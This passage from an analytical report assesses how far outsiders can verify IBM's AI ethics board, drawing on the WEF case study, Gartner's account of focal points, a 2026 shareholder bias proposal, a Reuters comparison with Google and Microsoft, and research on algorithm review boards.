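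IBM's July 2026 page about the renamed board lists principles, tools and partnerships but no individual decisions. IBM still seems to have publicly explained the board's refusal of only one client project, the fever-detection request from the first months of the pandemic.

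## How far can outsiders check the process?

IBM doesn't publish the board's case files, so outsiders have to judge the process from descriptions of it. Some of these descriptions come from organisations outside the company, and IBM has used one, a 2021 study, as evidence of its standing in AI ethics.

### The World Economic Forum case study

On September 28, 2021, the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center published *Responsible Use of Technology: The IBM Case Study*, the second in a series that began with Microsoft. It examined IBM's norms, tools, governance structures and research, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab. The Forum wanted to encourage other organisations to put technology ethics into practice, and to promote discussion and evaluation of IBM's methods. An auditor would instead have sampled cases, checked whether focal points had referred the right ones,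 and found out whether project teams had met the board's conditions.

The publishers gave different impressions of how much they had evaluated. Green and Lim wrote that there might "over time" be ways to measure companies' successes and failures, which implies that nobody had yet measured them. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, in *Can AI Ever be "Ethical"?*, described its work with the Forum as an effort to "assess and report" IBM's success. The center's announcement of the study, *Ethics Center, WEF Help Firms Operationalize Ethics in Technology* (2021), went further, calling the result a "clear and proven pathway" to responsible technology. Green and Lim's version is more believable, because Green worked on the study and the announcement cites no measured results.

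The Forum's summary, Green and Lim's article and Ganapini's review all leave out how the researchers gathered their evidence. Readers can't tell from them whether the researchers spoke to focal points or relied on the board's leaders, or whether they saw any cases.

The Forum also had ties to IBM. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, co-chaired the steering committee of the Forum's Global AI Action Alliance, which began work eight months before the study appeared. Besides the governance structure it had promised to share with the alliance's members, IBM offered them consulting expertise, according to the World Economic Forum's *Supplemental Information* (2021). The Notre Dame lab called the study "independent", but IBM and the University of Notre Dame had jointly founded the lab in 2020, and the study described the lab's founding as a key moment in IBM's work on ethics. IBM then wrote in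 its 2021 environmental, social and governance report that the Forum and the Markkula Center had "recognized IBM as an AI ethics leader".

The study's description of the board may still be accurate despite these ties. Its basic facts, such as the existence of focal points, match what IBM has said elsewhere. But the ties make the study weak evidence that the board decides cases well. Ganapini, who admired IBM's approach and disclosed a tie of her own, argued that private companies can be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight, clear laws and an informed public.

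### The benefits Gartner reported

Gartner's 2023 case study started from the problem that ethical principles are often too abstract for project leaders to apply, while lawyers and review boards can't see how the business is really using AI. Focal points are meant to close that gap. Gartner credited them with four benefits, which Reed lists without giving a figure for any. The last column of the table below suggests what IBM could measure to test each one.

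| Benefit | How focal points are meant to produce it | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics reviews at scale | They start reviews and promote compliance in their own units | The share of each unit's AI projects that get a review |
| A shared view of AI ethics | They connect with technical and business leaders across the company | Whether focal points in different units reach the same decision on the same test case |
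| Faster completion of low-risk projects | They settle these cases without the board | Days from request to decision, before and after the change |
| A better-prepared board | They guide projects early, so the board can review the remaining cases more efficiently | Time the board spends on each case |

The last two benefits concern speed. A focal point who approves a project in an afternoon saves time but may still be making a mistake. The four claimed benefits do not include catching more harmful projects, which is what people outside IBM would most want to know about.

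IBM also has a commercial reason to present its own process as a success. The IBM web page that carries Reed's article ends with offers of watsonx.governance, other governance products, and consulting on the EU's AI Act. But IBM has a reason to make the process work too, since a public failure would embarrass the people selling the software.

### The missing figures

IBM does not seem to have published how many use cases focal points assess each year, how many they send to the board, or how many of those the board approves, changes or refuses. These totals would help outsiders considerably.

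IBM does publish other figures connected with ethics. In 2021 it set a goal of giving 1,000 business partners training that included technology ethics by the end of 2022. Its 2023 Impact Report lists more than 600 suppliers trained in technology ethics. These figures don't show how IBM applied its principles to difficult contracts. In the governance table of IBM's *Data and Policies*, the only entry for 2025 is the number of countries in which the company operates.

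Client confidentiality may explain why IBM doesn't describe individual cases, but yearly totals wouldn't identify anyone. Totals alone wouldn't show whether focal points were too lenient, though. If, for example, they assessed 2,000 use cases in a year and sent 20 to the board, the other 1,980 might have been harmless, or the focal points might have missed problems. IBM could check by having a second reviewer re-examine 100 of the 1,980 without seeing the first decision, and publish how often the two reviewers disagreed.

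### The shareholder request for a report on bias

In 2026 a shareholder tried to make IBM disclose more about how it removes bias from its AI models. The National Center for Public Policy Research, which owned at least seven shares, asked the company's directors for a report. It worried mainly about overcorrection, arguing that adjusting a model to avoid "disparate impact", meaning unequal outcomes for different groups, could make the model less accurate. It also cited a White House order against "woke" AI.

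The directors recommended voting against the proposal. IBM replied in its proxy statement that the information was already public, in the technical reports and documentation for its Granite models and in its submissions to Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores companies on what they disclose about areas such as training data, evaluation, risks and governance, and IBM's 95 percent was the highest score in the index's three years. The company added that clients build their own systems on its models, and that it gives them tools to deal with bias as they train those systems. Shareholders rejected the proposal on April 28, with 2.4 percent of the votes in favour, according to IBM's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

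Some analysts thought IBM's reply moved too much of the work to customers. In *IBM shareholder proposal demands IBM defend AI bias protocols* (2026), a CIO.com article, Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group called the company's position normal for the industry but said accountability was "the victim". He wanted independent audits and clearer disclosures. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that by pointing to what customers could do, IBM was admitting that its work on the model was only a beginning. Mike Leone of Moor Insights & Strategy sided with IBM, saying the company disclosed more than most vendors and that a new report would mostly repeat what was already available.

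Leone is probably right about the models. But most of the material IBM cited describes models, and the ethics board reviews particular uses of them. If an insurer adapted a Granite model to sort claims, anyone could read how IBM trained Granite, but the model's documentation wouldn't show whether a focal point had looked at the insurer's plan or what conditions the board had set. In its reply, IBM said only that "responsible technology review boards" help to identify and address bias, and gave no example from its own board.

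IBM's argument about clients also makes the review more important. If bias can enter when a client trains a system, good documentation of the original model won't prevent it. The reviewers would have to ask what data the client plans to use, and perhaps require tests after training.

### What Google and Microsoft disclosed

In September 2021 Reuters published interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Each company described at least one difficult case, so readers can compare the three fairly directly.

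| | Google | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to | Software that imitates a voice from a short sample | Facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings |
| Reviewers | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Specialists in human rights, data science, engineering and other fields | About 20 department leaders |
| Timing | Request in September 2020, decision in October | More than two years of debate, full release in February 2021 | Early in the pandemic |
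| Decision | Unanimous refusal | Approval with restrictions | Refusal, with no vote reported |
| Resulting rule | No deals involving creditworthiness until the concerns were resolved | Verified consent from the person imitated, and approval of purchases by a team with trained staff | None reported |

Google gave the fullest account. Its cloud committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company, before adopting a general policy. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. It told the sales team that Google hoped to build credit products once research on unfair bias had caught up. Outsiders could later check whether Google had kept to this policy by looking for new credit-scoring deals. IBM gave a reason for its refusal but no general rule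 that outsiders could check in the same way.

Google's account had gaps too. It didn't name the financial firm, and the public learned of the decisions only because Reuters journalists had asked about them. All three companies chose which cases to discuss. The comparison also dates from 2021, and how open the companies are may have changed since then.

### Can an internal committee be independent?

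Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions with wide consequences on their own. They argued that an internal committee can't be truly independent, and that competition limits how much a company will reveal. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought that committees might be the best solution if they became transparent and independent, but he considered this unrealistic and preferred external oversight.

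The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation, which they compared to car safety rules, if it was flexible enough to keep up with new technology. They also said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest.

The appeal to financial interest is strongest when a harmful project would anger customers or attract publicity, and weaker when the people at risk are not customers. If a retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants unfairly, the retailer may be satisfied, and the rejected applicants may never learn that IBM built it. Another difficulty, raised by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is that companies asked to give up profits for a social goal will worry about their shareholders and competitors. He said the law should therefore bind all of them equally.

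IBM's reviewers can see a proposal before anyone builds it and can refuse one that is legal, which an outside regulator would find hard to do. An outside body could complement them by inspecting a sample of their decisions each year. None of the board members IBM has named is from outside the company, and IBM hasn't described any such inspection.

### What makes a review board work

Research on similar boards gives outsiders some idea of what to look for. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them worked at organisations with an algorithm review board, a committee that oversees how the organisation develops and uses algorithms. Five of the eight boards could decide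 whether a project went ahead, but the other three, including the only one at a technology company, could not.

When the researchers asked what made internal governance succeed, ten people mentioned fitting it into existing institutions, such as legal or privacy reviews. Six mentioned support from the organisation's leaders, and one of them said, roughly, that if your boss cares, you care. The most common obstacle, raised by 13 people, was the tension between responsible AI and profit. Six said responsibility was hard to enforce, especially where the board had no power to decide.

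IBM's published design does well on several of these points. The Integrated Governance Program handles ethics reviews alongside privacy and compliance, senior leaders oversee the board, and the fever-detection case shows that the board can refuse a project. Focal points also hold official roles, which may matter because one interviewee with a volunteer board struggled to get timely work from people whose main job was something else. But outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart how much IBM's leaders care, or what happens when a large contract is at stake.

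The interviewees also struggled to say how they would know whether a board was succeeding. Some wanted to count the mistakes reviewers caught, and one suggested a strong reputation and an absence of lawsuits. IBM is therefore not unusual in publishing no measure of success. But four people in health and finance said their organisations kept simple records, such as the number of reviews or approvals, so the basic totals missing from IBM's disclosures are practical to collect.

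Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective approaches. They based this on the opinions of a small, deliberately varied group of people interviewed in mid-2023. They did not test whether organisations with boards caused less harm than those without.

### Can employees object?

Employees could provide another check, since they may know about a troubling project before the board does. Partnership on AI's *How IBM's Responsible Technology Team Created Multiple Avenues for Employee Feedback* reports that in 2025 IBM joined a group of human-resources and technology leaders from several firms, who met monthly to learn about responsible AI. IBM also interviewed selected employees that year about how they would like to use AI in their own jobs.

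Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that IBM helped to found, based its account on conversations with senior leaders at the company. It concluded that employees speak more freely when leaders signal that they are open to feedback, and that acting on the feedback builds trust. These lessons are sensible, but employees know better than their leaders how free they feel to speak.

The interviews also dealt with employees' feedback on AI tools, such as whether an assistant makes their work harder, which is different from the concerns that go to the ethics board. A consultant who thinks IBM should turn down a police contract, for example, is challenging a sale, perhaps one that his manager needs to meet a target. Partnership on AI's summary doesn't mention anyone raising that kind of objection, or explain how IBM would protect a person who did.
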